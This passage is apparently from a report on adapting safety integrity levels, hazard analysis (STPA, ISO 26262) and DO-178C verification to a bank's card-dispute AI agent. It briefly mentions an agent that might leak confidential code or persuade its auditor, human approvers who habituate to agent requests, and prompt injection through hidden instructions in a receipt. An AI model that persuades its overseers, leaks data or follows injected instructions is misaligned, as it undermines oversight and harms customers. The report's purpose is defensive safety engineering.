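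Replacing levels entirely with assurance cases would be riskier. A standard contains the accumulated experience of an industry and sets a minimum that every developer must meet, while a developer writing a single assurance case may overlook something the industry learned long ago. Rushby cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After one crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. An assurance case also cannot supply a failure rate that nobody has measured, but if the case derives 10⁻⁸ from the use of SIL 4 techniques, a reviewer can at least see that step and reject it.

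### What a scheme for agents would inherit

If the bank gave its dispute agent the highest rigor tier, it could not infer from the tier how often the agent changes a phone number for a thief. Conventional levels do not provide such a figure even for ordinary code. The bank could use tiers to decide how much work to put into each function, but it would need separate evidence of how well the function performs.

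Bishop's argument about size would also apply to agents. A fixed list of reviews and tests will probably leave more faults in an agent with 40 tools and a long prompt than in one with three tools and a page of instructions. Nobody has shown that faults in prompts grow in proportion to length, as they tend to in code, but a scheme that ignored size would repeat a known weakness of IEC 61508.

The bank would also lack much of what may have made aviation's standards effective. It has no long history of similar agents to learn from, and its supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. It would need its own process for deciding what the agent must and must not do.

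The bank has one advantage over the aircraft industry because it can find out whether more rigor reduces common errors. Graydon and Holloway describe reliance on an untested standard as an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data to judge it. Suppose the bank expects a stricter tier to reduce wrong refunds from one case in 1,000 to one in 10,000. At 10,000 cases a day, wrong refunds would fall from about ten a day to about one. Reviewers could detect that drop within days if they can reliably recognize a wrong refund.

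The same check takes much longer for the function that stops thieves from changing contact details. At 20 attempts a day, the bank would need 150 days without a failure to claim, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate no higher than one in 1,000. If the supplier replaced the model on day 100, the count would have to start again.

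## Assigning a level to an agent whose tasks are open-ended

Before the bank can choose a rigor tier for its dispute agent, it has to work out what harm the agent's failures could do. Hazard analysis normally starts from a list of functions. Becker and colleagues had such a list for a car's brakes because designers had already settled what brakes do. An agent's functions depend on the instructions it receives. A customer may write that she doesn't recognize a hotel charge, that she is moving next week, and that her son will be asking about the refund. Nobody at the bank listed that combination of tasks beforehand, and later messages will contain other unlisted combinations.

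### Hazards that depend on the instruction

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for household robots. Conventional analysis takes a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and examines how each could cause harm. A robot that accepts any instruction in ordinary language has no such list. In one example, a robot delivers hot soup while a child is playing. Carrying soup and stopping for a child are both sensible, but an emergency stop that prevents a collision can also throw the soup over the child.

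The ARGOS system finds such hazards automatically. A parser picks out the important parts of the instruction, such as "child" and "delivery". The system looks these up in rules written by experts, for example that children move unpredictably and that a delivery has to stay stable. A language model then works out how up to three of these factors could combine to cause harm. In a second stage, the model writes a safety requirement for each hazard, using the robot's specifications and passages from ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. For the soup, the requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while it carries something hot.

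Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazards. Three people then scored a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. For uncovering rare or hidden risks, ARGOS averaged 7.3 out of 10. A language model without the expert rules averaged 6.4, and one told to reason step by step averaged 5.3, partly because it repeated itself, in one case describing the risk of slipping six times.

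ARGOS therefore seems to suggest better hazards than a plain prompt does. But the scores do not measure what share of a robot's hazards it finds, and one it misses could be the hazard that should have set the level. It may also miss a danger that depends on a property the expert rules don't cover. Chen and colleagues intend it to help experts, not replace them.

### Starting from tools and permissions

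The bank has an easier starting point than a household robot's maker because its agent can affect customers' accounts only through its tools, whatever customers ask for. An assessor can therefore list the agent's permissions and ask what is the worst it could do with each. The table is for an agent that can also send replies to customers.

| Permission | Worst direct result |
|---|---|
| Read messages and account records | None, as long as the information goes no further |
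| Send replies | A stranger learns a customer's private details |
| Issue refunds up to a limit | The bank pays refunds that it does not owe |
| Freeze cards | A customer abroad cannot pay for a hotel or medicine |
| Change contact details | A thief receives the security codes and empties the account |

This list stays the same however customers phrase their requests, but it is reliable only if each tool does one narrow thing. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could run shell commands, and permission to run any command is permission to do whatever the computer allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines reports of agents damaging users' files, gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, which may contain any code.

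The assessor also has to consider sequences of actions. Five permissions give 25 ordered pairs and 125 ordered triples, which a small team could review. An agent with 40 tools has 1,600 pairs and 64,000 triples, and each tool can act on different accounts and amounts. For an agent with that many tools, it is more practical to start from a bad outcome, such as an emptied account, and work backward to the tools that could contribute to it.

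Considering only what an agent's actions can do misses the harm that can follow when it does nothing. If a customer reports a stolen card and the agent fails to freeze it, the thief can keep spending.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers failures to act as well. Analysts use it in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries. They treat accidents as failures of control, where a controller may be a person, a team or a program, and a control action is a command that the controller gives. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

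1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask of each command how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

In the third stage, analysts consider four possibilities: nobody gives the command, someone gives it when it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. For the bank's agent, the results might look like this:

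| Command | Missing | Harmful when given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | A customer who needs the money goes without it | The bank pays a refund it does not owe | The shop has already refunded the customer, who gets paid twice | Not applicable |
| Freeze a card | A thief keeps spending | A traveler cannot pay | The freeze comes after the thief has spent the money | The card stays frozen after the dispute ends |
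| Change contact details | Fraud alerts go to a phone the customer no longer has | Security codes go to a thief | The new number takes effect before the account holder confirms it | A temporary number stays on the account after a trip |

In the fourth stage, the analyst looks for causes outside the agent as well as inside it. The agent might enter a thief's number because the prompt has no rule about confirmation, because an old record wrongly marks the thief's email address as verified, or because a manager turned off the confirmation step to clear a backlog.

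Mylius applied the method to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code, along with the staff and software meant to prevent this. He took one of 18 hazards from an existing threat model and traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes. Some were technical, such as a faulty reset function that nothing checked. Others were human or organizational, such as staff delaying a shutdown because managers wanted the work finished, or the agent persuading the person who audited its work.

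Mylius worked from a published description, not a running system, and did not have a second team analyze the same case by another method. His results show that STPA can find causes the description left implicit, though he accepts that other systematic methods might find them too. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

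STPA does not produce a level. It gives the bank a fuller list of hazards, and the bank still has to grade them.

### A level for the card-dispute agent

ISO 26262 is the most natural model for grading the agent, because people can sometimes prevent harm after the agent fails, as drivers can after a fault in a car. The standard's severity classes describe injuries, so the bank needs its own severity definitions. One possible set follows.

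| Class | Severity | Exposure: how often the agent meets a case in which the failure would do harm | Controllability: whether someone can prevent the harm after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small loss that the bank can absorb or repay | Less than once a year | Almost always |
| 2 | Days of serious hardship, later put right | A few times a year | Usually |
| 3 | Lost savings, or harm that nobody can put right | About once a month | Seldom or never |
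| 4 | | Daily | |

Adding the class numbers gives the level, from QM to D, as it does for cars.

| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund that the bank does not owe | S1 | E4 | C1: the bank can usually take the money back | QM |
| Freezes a card that a customer needs | S2 | E4 | C2: the customer can usually reach the bank by phone | B |
| Gives a thief control of the contact details | S3 | E4 | C3: warnings now go to the thief | D |

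The whole agent needs level D because the same model and prompt handle all three functions. Someone who rewords the prompt to improve refunds may also change how the agent responds to a thief. Developers can separate an aircraft's logging program from its elevator program, but nothing separates these functions inside the model.

Exposure is harder to rate for an agent than for a car. A driver meets only the situations on his own journeys, but one agent handles every customer's case, so a situation that is rare for any one customer can arise every day for the agent. All three failures are therefore rated E4. If the bank counted by case instead, the 20 daily attempts by thieves would be only one case in 500. An assessor might rate that as low exposure, E2, and the level for contact details would fall from D to B even though the number of thefts was the same. An agent's exposure can also rise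 because of its own weaknesses, unlike a car's exposure to icy roads, which does not depend on its brakes. If thieves learn that the agent is easy to fool, they will make more attempts.

### Whether human approval counts as control

The bank could have a clerk approve every change of contact details before it takes effect. If that counted as good controllability, the rating would fall from C3 to C1 and the level from D to B. Whether it should count depends on how often clerks would notice a thief's request.

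The best available figure for how often people refuse an agent's dangerous commands comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

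If clerks did no better, they would stop about three of the 20 thieves each day. Their approval would reduce the risk by a factor of about 1.2, whereas SIL 1 in IEC 61508 begins at a factor of ten.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing approval requests with an automated check. The testers had none of their own property at risk, so a clerk who has to answer for a theft may be more careful than they were. But the test used clearly dangerous commands, whereas a thief's request for a new phone number looks like any other customer's.

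Evidence from everyday work supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in their earliest reviews to 42.4 percent in their latest, while comments on the code fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The study cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would make the additional approvals reasonable. That would not help the bank much, because a clerk who has seen 500 honest requests in a row has good reason to expect another, and a thief can exploit that expectation.

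Reviewers also miss details. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising agents that operate a computer, participants missed small errors with large effects. On one task, ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any particular failure gets through, so a year without incidents does not show that approval is working.

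Workload is part of the reason, since reviewing 10,000 cases a day at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, or more than ten full-time clerks. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people to confirm only decisions that could lead to a real loss. If 400 customers a day asked to change their contact details, one clerk could review those requests in under three and a half hours.

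How much the clerk's review helps also depends on what the clerk sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links user review to 105 of its 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans its agent proposed but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan for reasons of taste, so the comparison does not measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that they engage more with a question they can understand. A clerk who has to call the old number before approving has a better chance of catching the thief than one who sees only "Approve update?"

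The bank can cheaply run the kind of controllability trial that Van Eikema Hommes wanted for cars, by mixing simulated requests from thieves into the clerks' normal work. If clerks caught 30 in a row, the bank could claim with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten such requests. Until it has such a result, it should keep C3.

### Removing a permission

The bank can lower the level more dependably by removing the agent's permission to change contact details. The agent would pass those requests to a clerk, and the worst remaining failure in the table would be a wrongly frozen card, at level B. If the bank also removed the permission to freeze cards, only refunds would be left, at QM.

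Each removal has a drawback. Clerks would have to deal with the 20 thieves themselves, and a stolen card would stay active until someone read the customer's message. Lowering the agent's level reduces the customer's risk only if the people who take over the task do it better.

The bank could instead keep the permission but narrow it by having the tool's code hold every new phone number until the account holder confirmed it through the old one. Most thieves would then fail even if they fooled the agent, so C3 could become C1 and the level would fall to B. However, the tool's code would need the stricter treatment, and customers who had lost their old phones would have to go to a branch.

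Doshi and colleagues make a broader case for narrow agents, arguing that a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes it hard to state precise safety requirements. Khlaaf likewise wants developers to define a system's operating conditions before they assess its risks. A bank that lets its dispute agent answer any request would lose the short list of permissions that made the analysis manageable.

### Harm from a combination of tools

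An agent can cause serious harm through several actions that each look acceptable. Doshi and colleagues describe an agent with three tools, for listing calendar events, changing them and sending email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's coworkers to explain why. All three tools work correctly and there is no attacker, yet the coworkers learn about the appointment.

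The bank's agent could do something similar even after losing its permission to change contact details. Suppose a thief claims not to recognize a payment and asks for a list of recent ones. The agent reads the record and sends the list. The thief then calls the bank, uses the list to answer the security questions, and gets a clerk to change the customer's phone number. The customer may lose her savings (S3), thieves try every day (E4), and a clerk would usually notice something wrong (C2). These scores add up to 9, so the agent needs level C, even though scoring its remaining permissions one at a time gave level B.

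Doshi and colleagues looked for such combinations by building a formal model of the tools, with labels for private data, and having a program check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. After they restricted where private data could go, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This method is much more thorough than a meeting of assessors, but it covers only the tools and labels in the model. If nobody had labeled payment histories as private, the check would not have flagged the thief's list.

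### Losses of money and privacy

Severity classes for cars rank injuries, which assessors can compare across victims. Financial losses are harder to rank because the same loss hurts some people far more than others. Khlaaf's scale for AI systems puts "significant" asset loss in the same category as death and smaller losses in lower categories, but it sets no amounts, so the bank would have to choose them.

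The level for refunds was based on rating a single wrong payment as a small loss, but a systematic fault affects every case that triggers it. If the refund limit is $200 and a fault makes the agent pay the maximum in all 10,000 of the day's cases, the bank loses up to $2 million. Basing severity on the most that one fault could cost before someone stops it would raise it to S2 or S3, and the level for refunds from QM to A or B.

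Privacy harms fit the classes even less well. A disclosure cannot be undone, so controllability is always C3 once the information is out. Severity depends on who receives it. A disclosed address may only bring junk mail, but it could lead to a death if a violent former partner gets it. The agent lacks the information to distinguish these cases, so an assessor who rates the worst plausible outcome will give most disclosures S3.

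### Harm when the agent does what it was told

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Suppose the bank's policy is to freeze a card whenever a customer disputes a payment. The agent follows the policy, and a customer abroad cannot pay for her hotel. Nothing malfunctioned, so an analysis that looks only for departures from the requirements would give this hazard no level, even though the customer is in the same position as if the agent had frozen her card by mistake.

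Khlaaf argues that doing what its developers intended does not make a system safe. In her example, a self-driving car has to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing into a lane if that would force another driver to brake, accelerate or turn sharply. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash, because that requirement doesn't cover other drivers.

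STPA handles this case better than a list of malfunctions does, because analysts ask whether a command is unsafe in its circumstances, whatever the policy says. The bank should therefore assign a level to the outcome, a traveler left without money, and apply that level to both the policy and the agent. If the policy is at fault, more rigorous testing of the agent would only confirm that it follows the policy, and customers would still be stranded.

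### The assessor's discretion

Most of the classes for the bank's agent are matters of judgment, and a different assessor could reach a very different result. An assessor who counted exposure by case and accepted a clerk's approval as good control would rate the contact-details failure S3, E2 and C1. These ratings add up to 6, so this failure, which empties a customer's account, would need only ordinary quality procedures. Neither choice is absurd on its own, and both would make approval cheaper.

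A language model might seem to be a more consistent assessor. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on automotive hazard analysis, using 3,000 cases from industrial projects. In every case, a car produces drive force that the driver did not ask for, while the road, weather, traffic and speeds vary. Certified engineers had rated the original cases. When two engineers reviewed each one again, they agreed on about 90 percent of the ratings. They were reviewing existing ratings, so engineers who started from scratch might agree less often.

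The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but they described the chain of events poorly, and their ratings were even worse. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings on a measure that weights every class equally and equals 1 for perfect answers. The best model scored 0.261 on the ASIL. On controllability, the best score was 0.216, and a simple set of rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

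In one case, a car was slowing down at 40 km/h and a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, was crossing 33 meters ahead. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and assigned ASIL B, while a model rated the situation uncontrollable and assigned ASIL D. Overrating this hazard would only waste effort, but underrating a hazard is more dangerous. Prompting the models to write out their reasoning made underrating more common, and the share of hazards needing ASIL A, B or C that they rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent.

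These results cover one type of malfunction, and later models may do better. But the ratings were weakest for exposure and controllability, the two factors that moved the bank's result from D to QM. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) adds that the software around a model can introduce its own hazards. The paper applied STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and found that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, and that a tool could release a report that still contains known errors.

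Mylius defends expert judgment where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. The bank can accept that and still limit the assessor's freedom by defining the classes before anyone rates the agent, counting exposure for the whole agent, and giving credit for controllability only after a trial. Where it has no trial results, it could follow Van Eikema Hommes and use severity alone. Contact details would then get the highest level regardless of the assessor's opinion of the clerks.

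## Whether prompts count as requirements, design or code

An integrity level determines how strictly developers must treat each thing they produce, but the treatment also depends on its type. Reviewers check requirements for accuracy, for example, and code for agreement with the design. Before the bank can apply a level to its dispute agent, it has to decide which of these checks the prompt must pass.

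AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes how aviation developers refine high-level requirements into a design and then translate the design into source code. The design consists of an architecture and low-level requirements for each part. DO-178C also covers parameter data items, configuration data that change how the software behaves without changing the program.

| Item | What reviewers check | What developers link it to | When coverage is complete |
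|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | Accuracy, consistency, agreement with the system's requirements | System requirements, design, tests | Tests exercise every requirement |
| Design | Agreement with the high-level requirements | High-level requirements, code, tests | Tests exercise every low-level requirement |
| Source code | Agreement with the design | Low-level requirements | Tests based on the requirements run as much of the code as the level demands |
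| Configuration data | Correct structure and values, with nothing extra | High-level requirements, checks of each value | The checks include every element |

Writers have not agreed on whether prompts are requirements, design or code. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) describes them as holding both developers' intent and critical design decisions. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) places them between specification and execution. Earlier work has called software built around prompts "promptware", "prompt programs" and "AI chains", according to *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025).

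Suppose the bank's prompt contains the sentence "Never refund more than $200 without approval." It could belong in any of the four rows.

### The refund limit as a requirement

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that requirements describe what a system is to do, not how to do it. The refund sentence has that form and is worth reviewing as a requirement. A reviewer might ask whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole dispute, since a limit on each refund could let a customer receive two payments of $150. They might also ask who can give approval, because a thief could write that a manager has already agreed.

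The answers would improve the rule, but they would not show what the agent will do. Developers normally build something to meet a requirement, but here they have built nothing that corresponds to this one. The bank can trace the sentence up to its refund policy and down to a set of tests, but not to any part of the model. Coverage would be complete once tests had exercised every requirement with normal and abnormal inputs. DO-178C requires roughly that at level D, and more at the levels above it.

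A prompt also differs from an ordinary requirements document because rewording it can change the agent's behavior on the next case. Rewording an aircraft's requirements after certification does not change how the aircraft flies. The bank therefore needs to keep its requirements outside the prompt. If the prompt were the only record of the refund limit and someone typed $2,000 by mistake, testers who worked from the prompt would take $2,000 as correct.

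### The refund limit as design

The bank could instead instruct the agent to compare the amount with $200 before calling the refund tool and, if it is higher, to call the approval tool and wait for an answer. These instructions are close to low-level requirements. A reviewer who compares them with the policy might notice that they apply the limit to each refund separately, although the policy limits the total for a dispute.

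In conventional development, a programmer would next turn the steps into code, and someone would check the code against them. An agent has no such stage, because the model goes straight from the text and the customer's message to an action. Bloomfield and Rushby note that showing an implementation meets its specification depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which is rarely feasible for learned behavior. Each step therefore links up to the policy and across to its tests, but there is no code to link it to.

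The more detailed wording does help testers. They can use the agent's log, which records its tool calls in order, to check whether it asked for approval before it paid. With a bare prohibition, they can examine only the final payment. Coverage under the detailed wording could mean testing each step at least once, including the case in which the approver says no.

### The refund limit as source code

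*PromptPex* (2025), which proposes a way to generate prompt tests automatically, observes that prompts embedded in software act like programs, often with well-defined inputs and outputs. If a prompt is treated as a program, the model that runs it serves as its interpreter.

A reviewer can learn a lot about a program's behavior from its source code because the programming language defines what the code does. The expression "amount > 200" has the same meaning every time the program runs. No comparable definition determines what a model will do when its prompt contains the words "never" and "approval". The reviewer can predict the agent's behavior from the prompt only as far as the model follows instructions, and the prompt contains no evidence of how well it does.

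Links between prompt sentences and requirements are useful and can be followed in both directions. If a sentence has no matching requirement, like the forgotten account number 99999 in the refund tool, either someone failed to record a requirement or the sentence should be removed. Links from a sentence to the agent's behavior are much weaker. The agent might refuse a $500 refund because of the refund sentence or because of a general instruction to be careful, or the model might have refused without either.

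Statement coverage is not a useful measure for prompts, because the model receives the whole prompt on every run and a single test therefore exercises every sentence. Testers could get closer to MC/DC, the coverage measure for level A, by deleting a sentence, such as an instruction to refuse refunds above $200, and checking whether the results change. If the agent still refuses every refund above $200, those tests have not shown that the sentence has any effect. But the same prompt can give different results on the same case, so testers would need many runs with and without each sentence.

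They would also have to decide what counts as one instruction. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 prompts from the code-sharing site GitHub and used a language model to divide them into single instructions of 42 kinds. An expert who checked 100 examples found that the model got the kind of instruction right in 89.8 percent of them, but the text of the directions right in only 69.4 percent. The model repeatedly left complex blocks of instructions undivided. The study did not cover prompts for agents, which may be harder to divide because many of their instructions depend on the results of earlier steps.

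### The refund limit as configuration data

For record-keeping, the prompt best matches configuration data, because it is a separate file that the bank can change without rebuilding any software. *PDI's*, a guide to parameter data items by the consultancy AFuzion, gives calibration values and flight limits as examples.

*FTP1034* (2022), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the aviation standards, explains the two objectives for such files. The file must contain everything the high-level requirements define and nothing more, and each value must be correct and consistent with the others. From level C upward, developers must also show that their checks covered every element. The forum calls this "in some sense, equivalent" to structural coverage, and suggests linking each element to its test cases and results as one way to show it.

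These checks reveal something about behavior when the data have a fixed form. The forum's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) describes an engine controller with level A software. Errors from a pressure sensor could make the engine flame out, so each sensor needs its own table of corrections. The requirements specify the table's size and the range of its values before certification. The factory later fills in the numbers for each unit and checks them in an acceptance test. A reviewer who sees a number within the range knows that engineers have already tested the program with such numbers.

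The data can be checked separately only if that testing has been done first. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), developers must have shown that the program can handle every permitted value and is robust against files with an invalid structure. The bank cannot show this for a prompt because the permitted values would include any paragraph someone might write. It could come closer by keeping the sentence fixed and changing only the number. If it tested the agent with limits from $50 to $500, it would have some grounds for later changing the limit within that range.

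The consistency check is easier to apply to prompts. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to search 1,262 prompt changes for contradictions developers had introduced. It flagged 205 changes, and two researchers confirmed 15 of them. In one case, a developer reduced the code requested at a time from 400 lines to 150 but left 400 in a later sentence. The bank could make the same mistake by raising the refund limit to $250 without updating an example in which the agent sends a $220 refund for approval. Fifteen is probably an undercount, since the researchers reviewed only the flagged changes.

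### The same rule inside the refund tool

The bank could also write the rule into the refund tool, which would refuse any payment above $200 unless an approval record existed. A reviewer could then predict the tool's behavior from its code, and developers could trace the requirement to the code that implements it and back. The decision has two conditions, so three tests are enough for MC/DC: $250 without approval, $150 without approval and $250 with approval. A careful tester would also test the boundary with $200.00 and $200.01.

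The programmer still has to make the tool check for approval in a record that only staff can create, not in the agent's summary of what the customer wrote. If the policy limits the total paid in a dispute, the tool must also count earlier payments. But once the code is correct, the limit holds whatever the prompt contains and whichever model the bank uses.

The refund limit holds only for payments that go through that tool. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 gave the agent several routes to similar powers. A control on one route might therefore not cover another, though they did not confirm that anyone could exploit these gaps. If the bank's agent could also issue goodwill credits through a second tool, it could pay a customer $500 that way and the refund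 limit would not block the payment.

The sentence should stay in the prompt even when the tool enforces the rule, because without it the agent may promise a customer a $500 payment that the tool then blocks. That would be embarrassing, but the bank would not lose the money, so it can treat the sentence less strictly than the code.

Some rules, such as "Be suspicious if the customer seems to be reading from a script", cannot move into a tool because they depend on judgment that the bank cannot express in code. For these rules, the most cautious choice is to treat the prompt as source code for an interpreter that nobody has verified. The bank would still review the text and link it to requirements, but it would claim only what its tests had shown about the agent's behavior.

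### How developers treat prompts in practice

The available studies cover open-source projects, where few developers treat prompts as strictly as any of the four rows would require. Tafreshipour and colleagues traced prompt changes in 243 repositories, each with at least ten contributors and 50 stars from users. Additions made up 30.1 percent of the changes and removals only 8.8 percent, so prompts tend to grow. Of 931 commits (saved sets of changes) that altered a prompt, 204 mentioned the change in the commit message. Most of those messages were as vague as "Update prompts", and only 62 commits, about 7 percent of the 931, had a message that described the change specifically.

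Tests were also rare. The researchers tried to run the prompts from 101 projects before and after a documented change, to see whether the change had the intended effect. Only seven projects had suitable tests or example inputs. The study reports that responses often did not match what the developers intended, but seven projects are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Dai and colleagues found more testing in 2026, though most of it was conventional. They recorded the kinds of test in repositories with at least 100 stars, but did not judge how well the tests worked.

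| Kind of test | Projects out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks on the agent | 78 (49.7%) |
| Tests with malicious instructions in the agent's input | 8 (5.1%) |

The last kind of test matters most for the bank's contact-details function, since a thief's message is malicious input. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that instruction files for coding agents often mention code quality and maintainability but seldom security. It also cites earlier research that found such files change through frequent small additions.

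Even if a bank keeps better records than a volunteer project, it would have to measure how reliably its own agent obeys the refund sentence, because a rate from another prompt, another model or more honest customers might not apply. Suppose the bank sends the agent 300 realistic requests for unapproved refunds of more than $200, and the agent refuses them all. By the 3/n bound, the bank can claim with 95 percent confidence that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than one such case in 100. If 400 customers a day make such requests, that still allows for nearly four wrong payments a day, which is a good reason to put the limit in the tool.

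### The model as purchased software

The model's weights, the numbers set in training, need separate treatment because the bank did not write them. They resemble software bought from a supplier that discloses little about how it was built. At level D, DO-178C no longer requires developers to submit low-level requirements or source code as evidence. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* gives easier use of commercial software as the main benefit of that change. A bank that aimed no higher than level D could test the model against the bank's own requirements without examining its internals.

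From level C upward, the bank would need evidence about the design and the code, and even a more open supplier could not provide all of it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that nobody can trace the effect of a single parameter on a learned model's output, so the bank would have no equivalent of a line of code to link to the refund limit.

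The model can also do many things the bank never asked for, such as write poems or computer programs. Aviation's nearest term is extraneous code, meaning code or data left by an error, whether or not the program can run it. Developers are supposed to remove it or show that it is absent from the finished program. No requirement calls for the model's extra abilities, but they are not errors, and the bank cannot remove them because the same weights also handle card disputes.

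Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The hazards depend on where the software is used, which the supplier of a general-purpose model does not know. A supplier's safety report therefore cannot replace the bank's own analysis of refunds, card freezes and phone numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most valuable to the developers who build on it. For the bank, one such claim might be a measured rate at which the model follows instructions in a customer's message instead of those in the prompt.

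### Substitutes for structural coverage

Learned models have no agreed counterpart to structural coverage. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much of ISO 26262 would still apply to such a model. They gave each recommended method a weight of one and each highly recommended method a weight of two, then averaged over the four ASILs. For an uninterpretable model with a specification, 97 percent of the testing methods still applied, but only 26 percent of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, did. These scores measure whether a team could carry out the methods, not how many faults the methods would find.

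Counting the units in the network that become active during tests would not measure coverage well, because a unit does not have a known purpose as a branch in code does. A high count would not show that the tests had exercised the refund limit, and an inactive unit would not point to a missing requirement.

Counting situations is more informative. Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications and explicit requirements for data sets where a full specification is impossible. For the refund rule, the bank might list three amounts (below, at and above the limit), three kinds of approval (none, genuine and falsely claimed by the customer), five languages, and whether the customer has already had a refund. That makes 90 combinations, or 27,000 tests at 300 per combination. If all 300 tests of a combination passed, the bank could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate for that combination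 was below 1 percent. Testers could also see which combinations they had not yet covered.

The grid includes only the factors that someone thought of. A receipt with instructions to the agent hidden in its small print would not fit any of the 90 combinations. Salay and Czarnecki similarly argue that training data cannot replace a specification, because the data contain a limited number of examples while a specification can cover unlimited inputs. Automatic test generation makes the grid easier to fill, but tests derived from the prompt cannot reveal a rule that the prompt omits.

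Developers of aircraft software measure structural coverage largely to find unintended functions. Neither counting active units nor filling a grid of situations finds them in a model. The bank can still limit the damage that unintended behavior could do. When developers can provide only weak assurance for a component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making another part of the system compensate, as the limit in the refund tool does.

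### What an approval covers

The bank's test results apply to one combination of model version, prompt, tools and retrieved documents. Aviation treats configuration data the same way if developers settle its contents before certification. The forum's 2020 paper explains that any later change to the file then requires an impact analysis, new verification and new certification.

This is hard to enforce when the model is rented. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) considers only networks whose weights stay fixed after development. The bank can meet that condition only if the supplier offers a fixed version and keeps it available. If the supplier replaces the model without changing its name, the bank's records will describe a system no longer in service, and the bank will not be able to tell from its own files. A new model may also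 need a new prompt. Three of the 62 specific messages that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied concerned a change of technology, such as adjusting a prompt for GPT-4 Turbo.

The documents that the agent looks up need control too. If someone adds a page to the bank's policy library that raises the refund limit to $500 in December, the agent may follow it even though nobody has changed the prompt. The bank could freeze the library and approve it together with the agent. Or, as with the engine controller, it could approve a process for changing the library, with rules about who may edit a page and who must check it. The second option is more practical, but the permitted range of a policy page is much harder to define than that of a correction table.

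Impact analysis identifies which parts of a program a small change affects, so engineers don't have to repeat every test. The bank can do this for its tools but not for the prompt, since new wording about refunds may alter how the agent responds to a request for a new phone number. Every prompt edit therefore requires a full set of tests.

Each edit also resets the count of thieves' attempts that the agent has stopped. With weekly edits, a version faces only about 140 real attempts, so even if the agent stops them all, the bank can claim only that its failure rate is below about 2 percent. The bank could run 3,000 simulated attempts overnight and, if the agent stopped them all, claim a rate below about 0.1 percent, but that claim holds only if the simulated thieves resemble the real ones.

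### Assurance that updates with the system

If a system changes every week, the evidence for its safety must be updated as often. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that multi-year certification cannot work for teams that release new models weekly or daily. He proposes making each piece of evidence a machine-readable record that names a safety property, the measure used, the result, the test conditions and the item tested. The record identifies the item by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

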